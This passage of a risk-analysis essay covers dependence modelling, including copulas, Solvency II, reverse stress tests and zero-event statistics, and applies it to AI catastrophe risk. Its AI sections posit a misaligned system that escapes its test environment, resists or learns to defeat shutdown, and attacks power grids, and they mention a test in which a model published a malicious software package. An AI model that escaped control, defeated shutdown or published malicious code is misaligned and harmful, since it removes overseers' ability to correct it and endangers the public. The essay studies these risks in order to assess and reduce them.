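MacKenzie and Spears offer a third explanation, that modellers knew the copula was flawed and had other reasons to use it. Of the eight modellers they interviewed before the crisis, five gave an opinion of the model. Four were critical, including two who had made important contributions to it. The fifth was more favourable but acknowledged that it underestimated extreme events.

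Bonuses were one reason the Gaussian copula remained the standard model. A trader who sold a ten-year product wanted the bank to count the expected profit at once, which required its accountants and risk controllers to accept the valuation. They almost always used the standard model. A trader who used a better model would have appeared to be taking unhedged risks, and might have lost money for years while everyone else priced with the standard one.

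The model also let traders at different banks negotiate over a correlation instead of a price. But two versions of the model might turn the same correlation into prices of 0.99% and 1.01%, a large enough difference to upset a deal. J.P. Morgan tried to get everyone to use one simple version. If they all agreed on it, one interviewee said, "it didn't matter whether it was a good model or not". Banks were working towards a precise figure for what other banks would pay, rather than for the chance that many borrowers would default together.

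These explanations are compatible. Bad inputs probably account for more of the mortgage losses than the missing tail dependence does, and the interviews help explain why banks kept a model their own staff distrusted. But the interviews were mainly about corporate CDOs, which are backed by company debt. Elsewhere, MacKenzie calls the mortgage CDO an "epistemic orphan", peripheral to specialists in both mortgage securities and corporate CDOs. The people who rated mortgage CDOs may therefore have known less about the model's limits than the interviewed modellers did.

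Around 2000, the mathematicians Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann publicly warned that correlation is only one special measure of dependence, and that risks with the same separate distributions and the same correlation can have very different joint extremes. Bouyé, Durrleman and colleagues repeated the warning in a paper on using copulas in finance, adding that even with a Gaussian copula, the measured correlation is a good guide only if each separate risk also follows a bell curve.

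The crisis also involved interaction, which no copula includes. Lenders who needed cash sold assets quickly, which pushed down prices and reduced what other lenders could recover. Suppose that two $100 loans each have a 10% chance of defaulting, and that a default costs the lender $50 if only one loan defaults and $70 per loan if both do. The contrast is $140 − $50 − $50 = $40. If the probability that both default is 0.032, this adds about $1.30 to an expected loss of $10. A model that assumes a fixed recovery rate, as the simulation by Coval and colleagues does, omits this amount whatever copula it uses.

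### One correlation matrix for a whole insurer

EU rules known as Solvency II require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst one in 200 years. Insurers without an approved model of their own use a standard formula. They first calculate the capital that each type of risk would need by itself, and then combine the amounts:

total = √(Σ cᵢⱼ Sᵢ Sⱼ).

Sᵢ is the capital for risk i, cᵢⱼ is the correlation between risks i and j, and the sum runs over every pair, including each risk with itself. The top-level matrix covers market losses, defaults by business partners, and life, health and non-life insurance. Seven of the ten correlations are 0.25, two are zero, and the correlation between defaults and non-life insurance is 0.5.

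An insurer that needs €100 million for market risk and €100 million for non-life risk must hold √(100² + 100² + 2 × 0.25 × 100 × 100), or about €158 million. The rules let it hold €42 million less than the sum because the two worst cases are unlikely to coincide. If a disaster large enough to cause record claims also caused a stock market crash, the insurer would need the full €200 million.

The formula is exact when losses jointly follow a normal distribution. Critics object that a single correlation matrix cannot describe extremes when losses follow some other distribution. Regulators chose the correlations to give about the right total at the one-in-200 level, so they already include some allowance for extremes. But correlations that are right at one level and for one mix of business can be wrong at other levels or for other mixes, as with the Gaussian copula at a correlation of 0.8.

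The formula also never gives a total above the sum of the parts, although the capital needed can exceed that sum. Suppose two independent policies each have a 0.4% chance of costing €100 million in a given year. Each has less than a one-in-200 chance of paying out, so neither needs capital by itself. But the chance that at least one pays out is 0.8%, so together they need €100 million. The excess arises because the one-in-200 cut-off excludes losses less likely than that, not because the policies are dependent or interact.

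An insurer that distrusts its correlations can calculate a worst case instead. *Hidden Dependence and Aggregate Tail Risk* shows how to find the highest possible value of a tail risk measure when the separate losses are known but their dependence is not. This value may be too cautious to act on, but it shows how much the usual total depends on the assumed correlations. Regulators' stress tests specify a combined event directly, so they don't need a correlation matrix.

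### Copulas for AI risk

Researchers already use Gaussian copulas to model AI errors. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses one to choose which language models to combine. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested how well a Gaussian copula predicts joint failure, using 67 models from 21 providers and 330 mathematics questions. All 67 models were wrong on the same 17 questions, or 5.2% of the total. A Gaussian copula fitted to every pair of models predicted that they would all be wrong on 2.3%.

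Adding tail dependence barely helped. A Clayton copula, which makes joint failures cluster in the tail, predicted 2.6%. Chen's explanation is that some questions defeat every model, as a shared cause does in the beta-factor model. If a share π of questions are like this and m models otherwise fail independently with probability α, the chance that all of them fail is

π + (1 − π)αᵐ.

With π at 0.05 and α at 0.10, two models both fail on 6.0% of questions, and ten models all fail on 5.0%. A Gaussian copula fitted to the pairs would predict a joint failure rate that keeps falling towards zero as models are added. In Chen's data, a simpler Gaussian copula with one correlation for all pairs was accurate for two models but underestimated the joint failure rate of all 67 by a factor of about 2.5.

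That factor is uncertain because it depends on only 17 questions, and its 90% interval runs from 1.7 to 3.4. The marking key may also have had wrong answers for some of the 17, which would make every model appear to fail them. Chen reports that an earlier version of the analysis used the correlation between the models' right-or-wrong results, 0.53, instead of the correlation between the hidden numbers, 0.78. That version predicted a joint failure rate of only 0.16%, which made the copula seem wrong by a factor of 32.

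Joint failure also depended on how Chen asked the questions. When 79 science questions were multiple-choice, at least one model answered each question correctly. When the models had to write their own answers to the same questions, all of them failed on ten. A developer who measured dependence between AI monitors on multiple-choice tests could therefore wrongly conclude that the monitors would never all fail together in use.

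Insurers now face the same problem when they cover AI risks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) notes that businesses rely on a small number of AI providers. An insurer may be able to absorb a large loss from one customer but cannot easily price a provider failure that affects many customers at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) distinguishes such single points of failure from outside triggers, such as a court ruling that makes AI developers liable for more kinds of harm, and from interactions between AI agents. A copula suits outside triggers best. A single point of failure is closer to Chen's shared cause, and failures that AI agents set off in one another need a model of contagion.

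*Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) acknowledges that there are too few AI disasters to estimate tail dependence directly, and argues that the only option is to borrow a value from events such as cloud outages. Borrowing a value is better than assuming zero, but it resembles the banks' use of share prices. An analyst who does this should show how the result changes across a wide range of values.

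In their December 2025 paper, Touzet and colleagues recommend copulas as one of several tools for AI risk. They suggest using them to represent risks that move together without assuming that one causes another. Their examples include correlated failures across several AI agents, and progress in AI that strengthens both cyberattacks and the defences against them. They warn that choosing the right copula can be difficult and list better methods for dependence and tail risk as a research priority. They don't recommend a particular copula or give any values for AI.

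*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, which Touzet and colleagues build on, lists t and Clayton copulas among the options but uses a Gaussian one in its worked example. The example is an invented delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. Using AI at all three stages cut the chance of a total cost or delay above 30 units from 17% to 5%, but raised the average of the worst 5% of outcomes from 50 to 63. The worst outcomes got worse because the example assumes a small chance of extreme failure at each AI stage, and the Gaussian copula may understate how often such failures would coincide.

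The example adds up the outcomes of the three stages, which assumes that failures are no worse together than separately. The method also allows other ways of combining them, and a model of AI catastrophe would need one. The copula could give the probability that a misaligned system and an international crisis coincide, but the analyst would still have to estimate how likely catastrophe is when they do.

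## Regulators' exercises: combined scenarios and reverse stress tests

In an ordinary stress test, a regulator chooses a severe scenario, which may combine several shocks, and asks firms to calculate their losses. In a reverse stress test, a firm assumes it has failed and searches for the combinations of events that could have caused the failure.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, ran an ordinary stress test on 11 life insurers in 2025. The scenario combined falls in interest rates, share prices and property prices with a rise in defaults (Sharecast News, *Life insurers clear stress tests*, 2025). The insurers' total capital surplus fell by £8.6 billion. To measure how these shocks interacted, the PRA would also have had to test each one separately.

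### Searching backwards from failure

A reverse stress test has five steps, illustrated here with an invented bank.

1. Define failure. The bank fails if it loses £15 billion.
2. List the vulnerabilities. The bank loses money when house prices fall and when interest rates rise.
3. Search for combinations of shocks that are just large enough to cause failure.
4. Rank the combinations by plausibility.
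5. Act on the most plausible ones, for example by making fewer risky loans.

If the bank has enough data, it can do the third and fourth steps together by calculating the most likely scenario that reaches the loss. Let x₁ be the fall in house prices and x₂ the rise in interest rates, both measured in standard deviations. Suppose the bank loses £3 billion for each unit of x₁ and £4 billion for each unit of x₂, and fails when its losses reach £15 billion, which happens on the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 15. If the shocks are independent and follow a bell curve, the most likely scenario on that line is the one with the smallest value of x₁² + x₂².

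| Scenario that costs £15 billion | Fall in house prices | Rise in interest rates | Likelihood relative to the top row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shocks | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1 |
| Interest rates alone | 0 | 3.75 | about 1/13 |
| House prices alone | 5 | 0 | about 1/3,000 |

A bank that tested one shock at a time would miss the way it is most likely to fail, even though the combined loss in this example is only the sum of the separate losses.

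For correlated shocks, the most likely failure scenario is x = LΣw / (wᵀΣw), where L is the loss that defines failure, w lists the loss per unit of each shock, and Σ contains the shocks' variances and covariances. With a correlation of 0.5, the shocks in this scenario are 2.0 and 2.2, and the chance of losing at least £15 billion rises from 0.13% to about 0.7%. Interaction also allows smaller shocks to cause failure. If the shocks are independent but their product x₁x₂ adds a further loss in billions of pounds, shocks of about 1.6 and 1.8 are enough.

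The answer is reliable only if the assumed distribution is, and a bell curve may understate how often extremes coincide. Many nearby scenarios are almost as likely, so a bank shouldn't prepare for only one.

### The UK rules

The UK's then financial regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), made reverse stress testing compulsory after the financial crisis. Langton (2009), in *FSA introduces reverse stress testing requirement*, reported in December 2009 that firms had 12 months to comply with the rule, which required them to find the scenarios most likely to make their business models unviable. According to Hamilton (2010), in *UK FSA Mandates Reverse Stress Testing in New Stress Testing Regime*, a business model becomes unviable when the market loses confidence in the firm. This can happen to a bank before it is insolvent, because lenders may withdraw their funding while its assets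 still exceed its debts.

Under the rules the PRA now sets for banks, a bank must test its business plan to failure, identify a range of circumstances that would make the plan unviable, and assess how likely they are (PRA, 2015). If the risk is unacceptably high, PRA guidance is that the bank should devise realistic countermeasures, allowing for the time it would have to carry them out, and consider changing the plan. The Bank of England also expects insurers to include reverse stress tests in their own risk assessments.

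None of these rules explicitly requires firms to consider combinations. The FSA told firms to consider cases where "one or more causes" would make their business unviable, so a firm could comply by listing single causes, such as a large fraud.

### Combined scenarios for insurers

Lloyd's of London is a market where groups of underwriters, called syndicates, sell insurance. In its Realistic Disaster Scenarios, syndicates estimate their losses from the same hypothetical events, before and after reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy to cover their own losses). In one scenario, two hurricanes strike the eastern United States in quick succession.

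A second hurricane can cost a syndicate much more than the first. Suppose each causes £100 million of claims, and reinsurance covers everything above £20 million for the first hurricane only. One hurricane then costs the syndicate £20 million and two cost it £120 million, so the interaction contrast is £80 million.

In 2026 the PRA ran a longer sequence, the Dynamic General Insurance Stress Test. *UK Insurers Urge Bank of England to Rethink 'Dynamic' Stress Test* (Seers and Tinson, 2026) describes three weeks in May when insurers faced a US earthquake, a hurricane, a UK windstorm, European floods, a cyber event and a market downturn. The PRA revealed the details only as the exercise unfolded, and insurers had to keep updating their estimates and plans.

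Business Quarter's *Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies* (2026) reports the results, which were published in November. The 25 participants, including Lloyd's, make up more than 80% of the UK general insurance sector. None fell below its required capital. The market downturn reduced the sector's capital the most, from 183% of the requirement to 158%. Before countermeasures, the combined scenario would have pushed most participants past their internal risk limits.

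Reinsurance covered about 72% of gross losses from the insured events, leaving insurers to pay 28%. If reinsurers had left a quarter of their share unpaid, insurers would have had to pay 46%. No reinsurer covered more than 10% of the participants' gross losses from any one event, so a shortfall that large is less likely to come from one failure. But some insurers share their reinsurance with other companies in their corporate group, and it was unclear how much protection would be left if several companies in the group suffered losses at once.

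Some insurers also counted on money from their parent companies. The exercise didn't test whether the parents could still afford to help in the same crisis, so it left out a combination that could matter a great deal.

The International Underwriting Association, a trade body, told Seers and Tinson that so many events in such a short time were "very unlikely". That is a fair point about probability, since a Californian earthquake doesn't make a British windstorm more likely. However, the exercise mainly tested crisis management, and a more likely pair of disasters would put pressure on the same staff, reinsurers and parent companies. The burden on firms is a stronger objection, since some cancelled staff leave to keep up. The PRA has no plans for another general insurance test before 2029.

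### Whether these exercises find what later happens

The record of ordinary stress tests is mixed at best. In July 2010, European regulators tested 91 banks and failed only seven. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but by November the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks' losses. The FSA cautioned that the results of the EU-wide exercise "are not forecasts", which is a reasonable defence of the method but does not excuse anyone who treated a pass as proof of safety.

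Regulators often base scenarios on the last crisis. The main stress scenario that the US Federal Reserve published in February 2023 assumed a deep recession and falling interest rates. A month later, Silicon Valley Bank collapsed after rising rates cut the value of its bonds. The bank was not yet part of the test, but the scenario would probably not have exposed its main weakness anyway.

People can also fail to prepare for a disaster after simulating it in an exercise. In July 2004, US officials simulated a hurricane, named Pam, that flooded New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later, before officials had finished the plans that came out of the exercise.

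There are too few of these cases to give a success rate, and famous cases may not be representative. An exercise may also lead a firm to fix a weakness, which prevents the failure that would have shown the exercise was right. Reverse stress tests are even harder to judge, because firms generally send them to supervisors and don't publish them.

In a reverse stress test, a firm that doesn't want to change its business also has an incentive to choose a scenario so extreme that no firm could prepare for it, or to call a troubling one implausible. In an ordinary test the regulator picks the scenario, but usually calls it only "severe but plausible" and gives no probability, so the test alone can't show how much a combination of shocks adds to expected loss. A combination that costs £10 billion more than the same shocks would separately adds £10 million a year if it happens once in 1,000 years,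 and £200 million a year if it happens once in 50.

Tests of individual firms can also miss how firms harm each other. Musselwhite (2025), in *PRA’s LIST 2025 reinforces Fitch’s view*, reports that the rating agency Fitch warned that a real crisis could differ from the life insurance test because markets are more interconnected than the test assumed. The Bank of England's system-wide exercises try to address this by including banks, investors and asset managers in one scenario.

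### Exercises and rules for AI

AI has begun to appear in these system-wide tests. Rees (2026), in *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*, reports that the Bank of England's current exercise combines a global recession with a fall in the value of AI companies. The Bank has discussed basing the next one on AI turmoil but has not decided. Its officials worry about a stock-market bubble, cyberattacks, and AI trading agents that all react to a shock in the same way. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that the complex financing of AI, together with higher interest rates and costs, makes several vulnerabilities more likely to cause trouble at the same time.

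Such a test would measure how AI failures affect the financial system, not whether AI developers or governments could contain those failures. No published exercise from 2025 or 2026 appears to test AI developers against simultaneous failures on different routes to catastrophe.

The EU asks developers to model risk, through its code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter, which is on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, covers the most advanced models. Its lead drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the obligations it addresses. A company that signs must identify the systemic risks from its model and write scenarios for each. It must then model each risk with "at least state-of-the-art" methods and estimate its probability and severity. Jackson and colleagues point out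 that the code doesn't define the state of the art and that there is no consensus on it.

Every company must consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. These form six pairs, but the modelling requirement doesn't mention pairs. Elsewhere, the code defines a source of systemic risk as a factor that "alone or in combination with other factors" might give rise to such a risk, and it lists the ability to trigger other systemic risks as a characteristic for companies to consider.

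A company must also decide whether the "overall systemic risk" is acceptable. It does so by applying its criteria to each identified risk, so it could accept the overall risk without examining how any two risks combine. Under the code, a more cautious company could identify a combination as a separate systemic risk, such as a major cyberattack while a model is out of control. That combination would then need its own scenarios, risk model and estimate.

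Touzet and colleagues suggest a stricter arrangement. Regulators would require developers to build models that account for dependence, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. Auditors would make it harder for a developer to choose only convenient scenarios. They could also repeat a reverse stress test with a different list of vulnerabilities to see whether the developer had left out an important combination.

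### A reverse stress test for an AI catastrophe

Suppose the catastrophe is an AI-caused blackout across several large countries that leads to at least 100 million deaths within a year. Working backwards, the disruption has to spread across those countries, and repairs have to take many months. In this simplified example, each of these can happen in two ways.

- The disruption spreads if a misaligned AI system attacks power grids and its developer can't shut it down, or if a hostile group attacks the grids with a stolen model and the grids' defences fail.
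- Repairs take many months if an international crisis stops countries from sharing equipment and supplies, or if repair crews rely on AI tools that no longer work.

Combining each cause of disruption with each cause of delay gives four sets of three failures. To check that a set is as small as possible, an assessor removes each failure in turn and asks whether the catastrophe would still happen. For instance, if a misaligned system causes the blackout but crews and foreign supplies are available, the assessor might judge that power would return within weeks and deaths would stay below the threshold. If the threshold were one million deaths, the first two failures might be enough, and the sets would change.

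The assessor then ranks the sets. In this illustration, each type of disruption has a probability of 0.005 over ten years, which includes the probability that the shutdown or the defences fail. If the failures are independent, the probability that an international crisis is under way at the time is 0.05, and the probability that the crews' tools fail is 0.04. The last column allows for links between the failures, based on three assumptions. Attackers tend to wait for a crisis, which raises the probability that a crisis is under way during an attack to 0.40. The crews' tools often run on the same model as the misaligned system, which raises their probability of failure to 0.50. Governments blame each other for the misaligned system's actions, which raises the probability of a crisis to 0.10.

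| Smallest set of failures sufficient for catastrophe | Probability if independent | Probability with links |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned system, failed shutdown, international crisis | 0.00025 | 0.0005 |
| Misaligned system, failed shutdown, crews' AI tools fail | 0.00020 | 0.0025 |
| Hostile attack, failed defences, international crisis | 0.00025 | 0.0020 |
| Hostile attack, failed defences, crews' AI tools fail | 0.00020 | 0.0002 |

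The links raise the total almost sixfold, from 0.0009 to 0.0052, if we ignore the small overlap between the sets. They also move the second set from joint last place to first, so an assessor who ranked the sets as if the failures were independent would give it too little attention. A model with only pairwise terms would miss all four sets.

The table also helps to compare remedies. A shutdown control that always worked would remove 58% of the total, and training crews to work without AI would remove 52%. The training may still be the better investment, because a misaligned system might learn to defeat the shutdown control, while crews who can work by hand are useful whatever caused the blackout. An agreement to keep sharing equipment during a crisis would remove the 48% that the training leaves, so the two together would block all four sets if both worked perfectly.

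A developer could not run this test properly by itself, because it controls the shutdown mechanism and the security of its models, but grid operators and governments control the repairs and the agreements. The search also covers only the failures someone has thought to list, so people from all these organisations should help write the list.

They could then check some of the assumptions in a live exercise like the PRA's. Partway through a simulated blackout, the organisers could announce that the crews' AI tools had stopped working, and measure how much longer the repairs took. The delay would be evidence about recovery times, which are inputs to multi-state models of risk.

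## What can be estimated without any past catastrophe

No AI catastrophe has happened, so analysts cannot count how often a combination of failures leads to one. Sometimes a quantity is hard to estimate because data are scarce, and more data of the same kind would help. In other cases the quantity is not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of that kind would be consistent with several different values. An analyst who mistakes an identification problem for a shortage may spend years collecting data that cannot determine the quantity.

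### Separate probabilities do not fix the joint one

Suppose one agency publishes the share of years in which someone steals a leading AI model, another publishes the share with an international crisis, and neither gives dates. After enough years, both shares would be almost exact, but nobody could work out how often thefts and crises fall in the same year. The shares imply only that

max[0, P(A) + P(B) − 1] ≤ P(AB) ≤ min[P(A), P(B)].

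These limits are called the Fréchet bounds. The lower bound matters only for common failures. For example, two failures that each occur in 70% of years must both occur in at least 40% of years.

In the running example, where each failure has a probability of 0.10 and the interaction contrast is 0.30, the bounds put the total risk between 0.010 and 0.040. Publishing the dates of the recorded failures would narrow this range, but adding another century of undated records would not.

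The range also depends on what the analyst assumes about the danger of the joint state.

| What the analyst knows or assumes, besides a danger of 0.05 after either failure alone | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Danger of 0.40 after both, and independent failures | 0.013 |
| Danger of 0.40 after both | 0.010 to 0.040 |
| A second failure never makes catastrophe less likely | 0.005 to 0.100 |
| Nothing | 0 to 0.100 |

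Statisticians call this approach partial identification. Each assumption narrows the range, and readers who reject an assumption can see the wider range that remains without it.

### Records that stop at the first failure

The dates of failures don't help if the first failure prevents anyone from observing the next. Suppose a developer withdraws each AI system after its first serious failure, either a security breach or a misaligned action. The records show which failure came first and when, but not when the other would have happened. Medical researchers have the same problem with causes of death, because someone who dies of heart disease can't later die of pneumonia.

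Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that a model with independent failures can exactly reproduce any data that record only the time and type of each system's first failure. For example, in one hypothetical case, breaches and misaligned actions each begin independently at a rate of 0.1 a year. In a second case, a hidden flaw appears at a rate of 0.2 a year and causes both failures a day apart, in random order. In both cases, systems have a first failure at a rate of 0.2 a year, and half of those failures are breaches. But if the developer left the systems running after the first failure, the other failure would follow within a month less than 1% of the time in the first case and every time in the second.

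A good fit to the observed deaths is not evidence that the risks are independent, although Tsiatis observed that researchers often took it as reassuring. In one of his examples, two risks are linked, and the true probability of surviving ten units of time when exposed to only one of them is 37%. The usual calculation, which assumes independence, fits the observed deaths perfectly but gives 14%.

Such records still limit the possible rates of failure. In *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, Bedford and Meilijson discuss such limits for a machine that can fail in two ways. Suppose that 100 AI systems run for a year, and the developer withdraws ten after a breach and ten others after a misaligned action. If the developer had left them all running, between 10 and 20 would have had a breach within the year, and between 0 and 20 would have had both failures.

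Data on variables that affect failure times, such as each system's access to the internet, can sometimes make a competing risks model identifiable. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) gives conditions under which this is possible. The result applies to models that assume a particular form for how the variables affect failure times, so the estimates depend partly on that form.

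After one of the two failures occurs, the developer could keep watching the system more safely by moving it into a sealed environment and recording whether the other failure follows. This would measure the rate at which one failure begins while the other is present, which is also an input to the four-state model of hazards. If systems behave the same way inside the sealed environment as outside it, the remaining problem would be an ordinary shortage of data.

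### What a record of zero catastrophes can show

If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper 95% limit on p of roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who reported no complications in samples of more than 30. By the same rule, 37 years without an inadvertent nuclear war rule out only yearly probabilities above about 8%. The exact formula is better for shorter records. With that formula, four years without an AI catastrophe rule out only yearly probabilities above 53%.

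The limit applies to the conditions in which the trials took place. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule also works for subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. For combined risk, the relevant subgroup consists of the periods spent in the joint state.

| Joint states observed, none ending in catastrophe | Upper 95% limit on the danger of the joint state |
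|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |

Thousands of uneventful months with one failure or none do not change the top row, but they do put an upper bound on estimates of how often the joint state occurs. If it has been absent for 100 years, its yearly probability is probably below 3%. Because the contrast can't exceed one, the yearly excess risk is probably below 3% too. This holds only if the future resembles those 100 years, which is a poor assumption for a technology that changes every few months.

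An upper limit is also a bad substitute for an estimate, because a figure that seems cautious can make a danger look less likely. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a screening programme in which Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the rate of false positives at no more than 3 in 13,000. Using that limit as the rate gives a 1.8% chance that the baby had the disorder, while the paper's best estimate of the rate gives 5.3%.

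Using upper limits for the danger of each failure alone would also understate how much worse the failures are together, because the interaction contrast subtracts those separate dangers. Suppose each failure has occurred alone 20 times without a catastrophe, which gives an upper limit of about 0.14 on its danger. If the true figures are 0.05 for either failure alone and 0.40 for both together, an analyst who used the limits for the separate failures would calculate a contrast of 0.12 instead of 0.30.

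### Survivors and their records

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that estimates based on observed frequencies systematically understate the probability of catastrophes that destroy all observers, because nobody survives to record them. If 1,000 civilisations each face a 1% yearly risk of extinction for a century, and another 1,000 face a 0.1% risk, about 366 of the first group and about 905 of the second will survive. All the survivors will have a record of zero extinctions, whichever risk they faced.

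An outsider who picked one of the 2,000 at random and found it alive would have some evidence that it was in the safer group. The survivors may not be able to reason this way about themselves, because they could never have observed their own extinction. If they can't, the rule of three does not apply to extinction.

Selection would also make joint states look rarer and safer than they are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 civilisations enter a joint state, 20 of those die out, and there are no other dangers. Of the 980 survivors, 30 have been in a joint state, which is about 3% instead of the true 5%. The survivors' histories also include no joint state that ended in extinction, although 20 of the 50 did.

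The problem is much smaller for catastrophes that leave most people alive. A disaster that killed 100 million people would leave almost 99% of humanity to record it. The absence of such a disaster is therefore ordinary evidence about how likely one is, even if the absence of extinction is not.

### How large an experiment has to be

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) derives a rule of thumb for how much more data it takes to estimate an interaction than a single effect, in an experiment with four equal groups. Estimating the average effect of one factor means comparing two halves of the sample. Estimating an interaction means combining the results of four quarters, which doubles the standard error, a measure of how far an estimate is likely to be from the truth. If the interaction is also half the size of the average effect, its ratio to its standard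 error is a quarter as large. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so researchers need 4², or 16, times as many observations to estimate the interaction with the same relative precision.

A study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect would then have only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. If it did find a statistically significant interaction, its estimate would on average be more than three times the true size.

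The factor of 16 applies when the interaction is half as large as the average effect. It falls to four if they are equal and to one if the interaction is twice as large. In the running example, one failure raises the probability of catastrophe by 0.05 when the other is absent and by 0.35 when it is present, an average of 0.20. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 0.30, so the factor is only about 1.8. Strongly superadditive failures are therefore relatively easy to detect, if researchers can produce both failures together.

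Weaker interactions are harder to estimate. In the test of AI agents by Ying and colleagues, leaving out the rules raised violations by about 46 percentage points on average, while the interaction between missing rules and pressure was about 10 points. If those are the true sizes, measuring the interaction with the same precision relative to its size would take about 80 times as many runs as measuring the effect of leaving out the rules.

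Researchers who begin with only one of the two settings must multiply their sample size by a different factor. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, gives the example of a study of 100 people that finds an effect in one setting. A new study would need 800 people to show with the same reliability that a second setting reduces the effect by 70%.

### Scoring near misses

Nuclear regulators also have very few catastrophes to count, so they study events that could have led to one. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, official reviews called for systematic study of operating experience, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a programme to do it. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the method. Analysts take a risk model of the plant, change it to match what went wrong, and calculate the probability that the reactor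 core would have been damaged.

If an event such as a loss of outside power disrupted the plant, the score is the probability of core damage given that event. If equipment was broken but no such event occurred, the score is the increase in the probability of core damage over the period when it was broken. An event generally counts as a precursor if it scores at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it scores at least one in 1,000. In 1996, a storm cut outside power to the Catawba 2 reactor in South Carolina, and a breaker that should have connected one of its emergency generators failed to close for over two hours. That event scored one in 500.

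The programme also looks for overlapping failures, which it calls windowed events. These closely resemble joint states. In one of its examples, a generator fails a test and turns out to have been broken for a month. The other generator was out of service for five days of that month. Suppose each day with one generator out adds one in 100 million to the probability of core damage, and each day with both out adds one in a million.

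| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Each outage assessed separately | (30 + 5) × 0.00000001 | 0.00000035 |
| Overlap assessed as well | 25 × 0.00000001 + 5 × 0.000001 | 0.00000525 |

Neither outage would count as a precursor by itself, but the two together would, and the five days of overlap account for 95% of the score. The NRC also assesses the operator's mistakes one at a time in a separate process, which usually leaves out overlaps between outages with separate causes. The precursor programme can miss these overlaps too, because its analysts look back no more than a year and operators don't usually have to report the failure of one of several redundant units.

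According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), analysts screened out 141 of the 165 event reports filed in 2024 and studied the other 24, nine of which were precursors. An inspection revealed one more precursor. Two of the previous decade's 74 precursors made up about 65% of the total risk, so the number of near misses is a poor guide to how much danger there was.

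Over a longer period, the scores let a regulator learn from events at every level of severity. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, the NRC evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005. Of these, 262 scored above one in a million, 26 above one in 1,000 and three above one in ten.

AI developers lack the reports and the plant models. Jackson and colleagues note that AI near misses are poorly documented. Participants in their workshop suggested copying NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which exists because companies were reluctant to share data directly with regulators. They also suggested protecting companies that report in good faith from legal consequences.

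The lack of a model is harder to fix. To score the test in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, an analyst would treat the open internet connection and the AI's biased reasoning as given, then estimate the probability of each remaining step to a disaster. If experts disagree about those steps by a factor of 100, their scores will differ by the same factor. Scoring the event against a smaller outcome, such as the shutdown of a hospital's computers, would leave fewer steps to guess.

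### Measuring the links

An analyst can also divide the path from a joint state to catastrophe into steps and measure some of them. Suppose a misaligned system is running during an international crisis, and catastrophe follows if the system escapes its test environment, staff fail to stop it within a day, and the damage is too great to repair. Experiments might give a probability of 0.30 for the escape, and exercises with distracted staff might give a probability of 0.25 that they fail to stop it. If experts can say only that the probability of irreparable damage after that is between 0.01 and 0.50, the probability of catastrophe in the joint state is between about 0.0008 and 0.04. This range is still wide, but it is much narrower than 0 to 1, and all of its width comes from uncertainty about whether the damage could be repaired.

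Each test must reproduce the conditions left by the earlier links. Suppose researchers test three safeguards 100 times each and none fails. The rule of three limits each failure probability to 3%, and multiplying the limits gives about 1 in 37,000 for all three failing, provided the failures are independent. If one attack can defeat all three safeguards, the joint failure probability could be as high as 3%, which is the Fréchet upper bound. Testing the second safeguard against attacks that have already beaten the first would help show whether the failures are independent.

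Measured links can also expose errors in parts of a larger model, though they can't show that the whole model is right. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing a model's estimates with the results of randomised trials before using those results as inputs.

### How much of the answer comes from the prior

Bayesian analysts start with a prior, a distribution that describes their beliefs before they see the data. A common choice for an unknown probability is the beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), which is equivalent to having seen *a* events in *a* + *b* trials. After *n* further trials without an event, the mean of the updated distribution is *a* / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

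Priors meant to be neutral can lead to very different answers when no event has occurred. Winkler and colleagues consider a new medical dye that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The upper 95% limit on the risk ranges from almost zero to 1.8%, depending on which supposedly uninformative prior the analyst chooses. They recommend basing the prior on real knowledge instead. With a prior based on an older dye, which harmed 0.15% of patients, the limit was 0.11%.

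The table applies the method to the danger of a joint state, with three invented priors.

| Prior | Average estimate with no joint states observed | After 10 without catastrophe | After 100 without catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical, Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 1% | 0.5% | 0.09% |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 8% | 1% |
| Worried, Beta(4, 6) | 40% | 20% | 3.6% |

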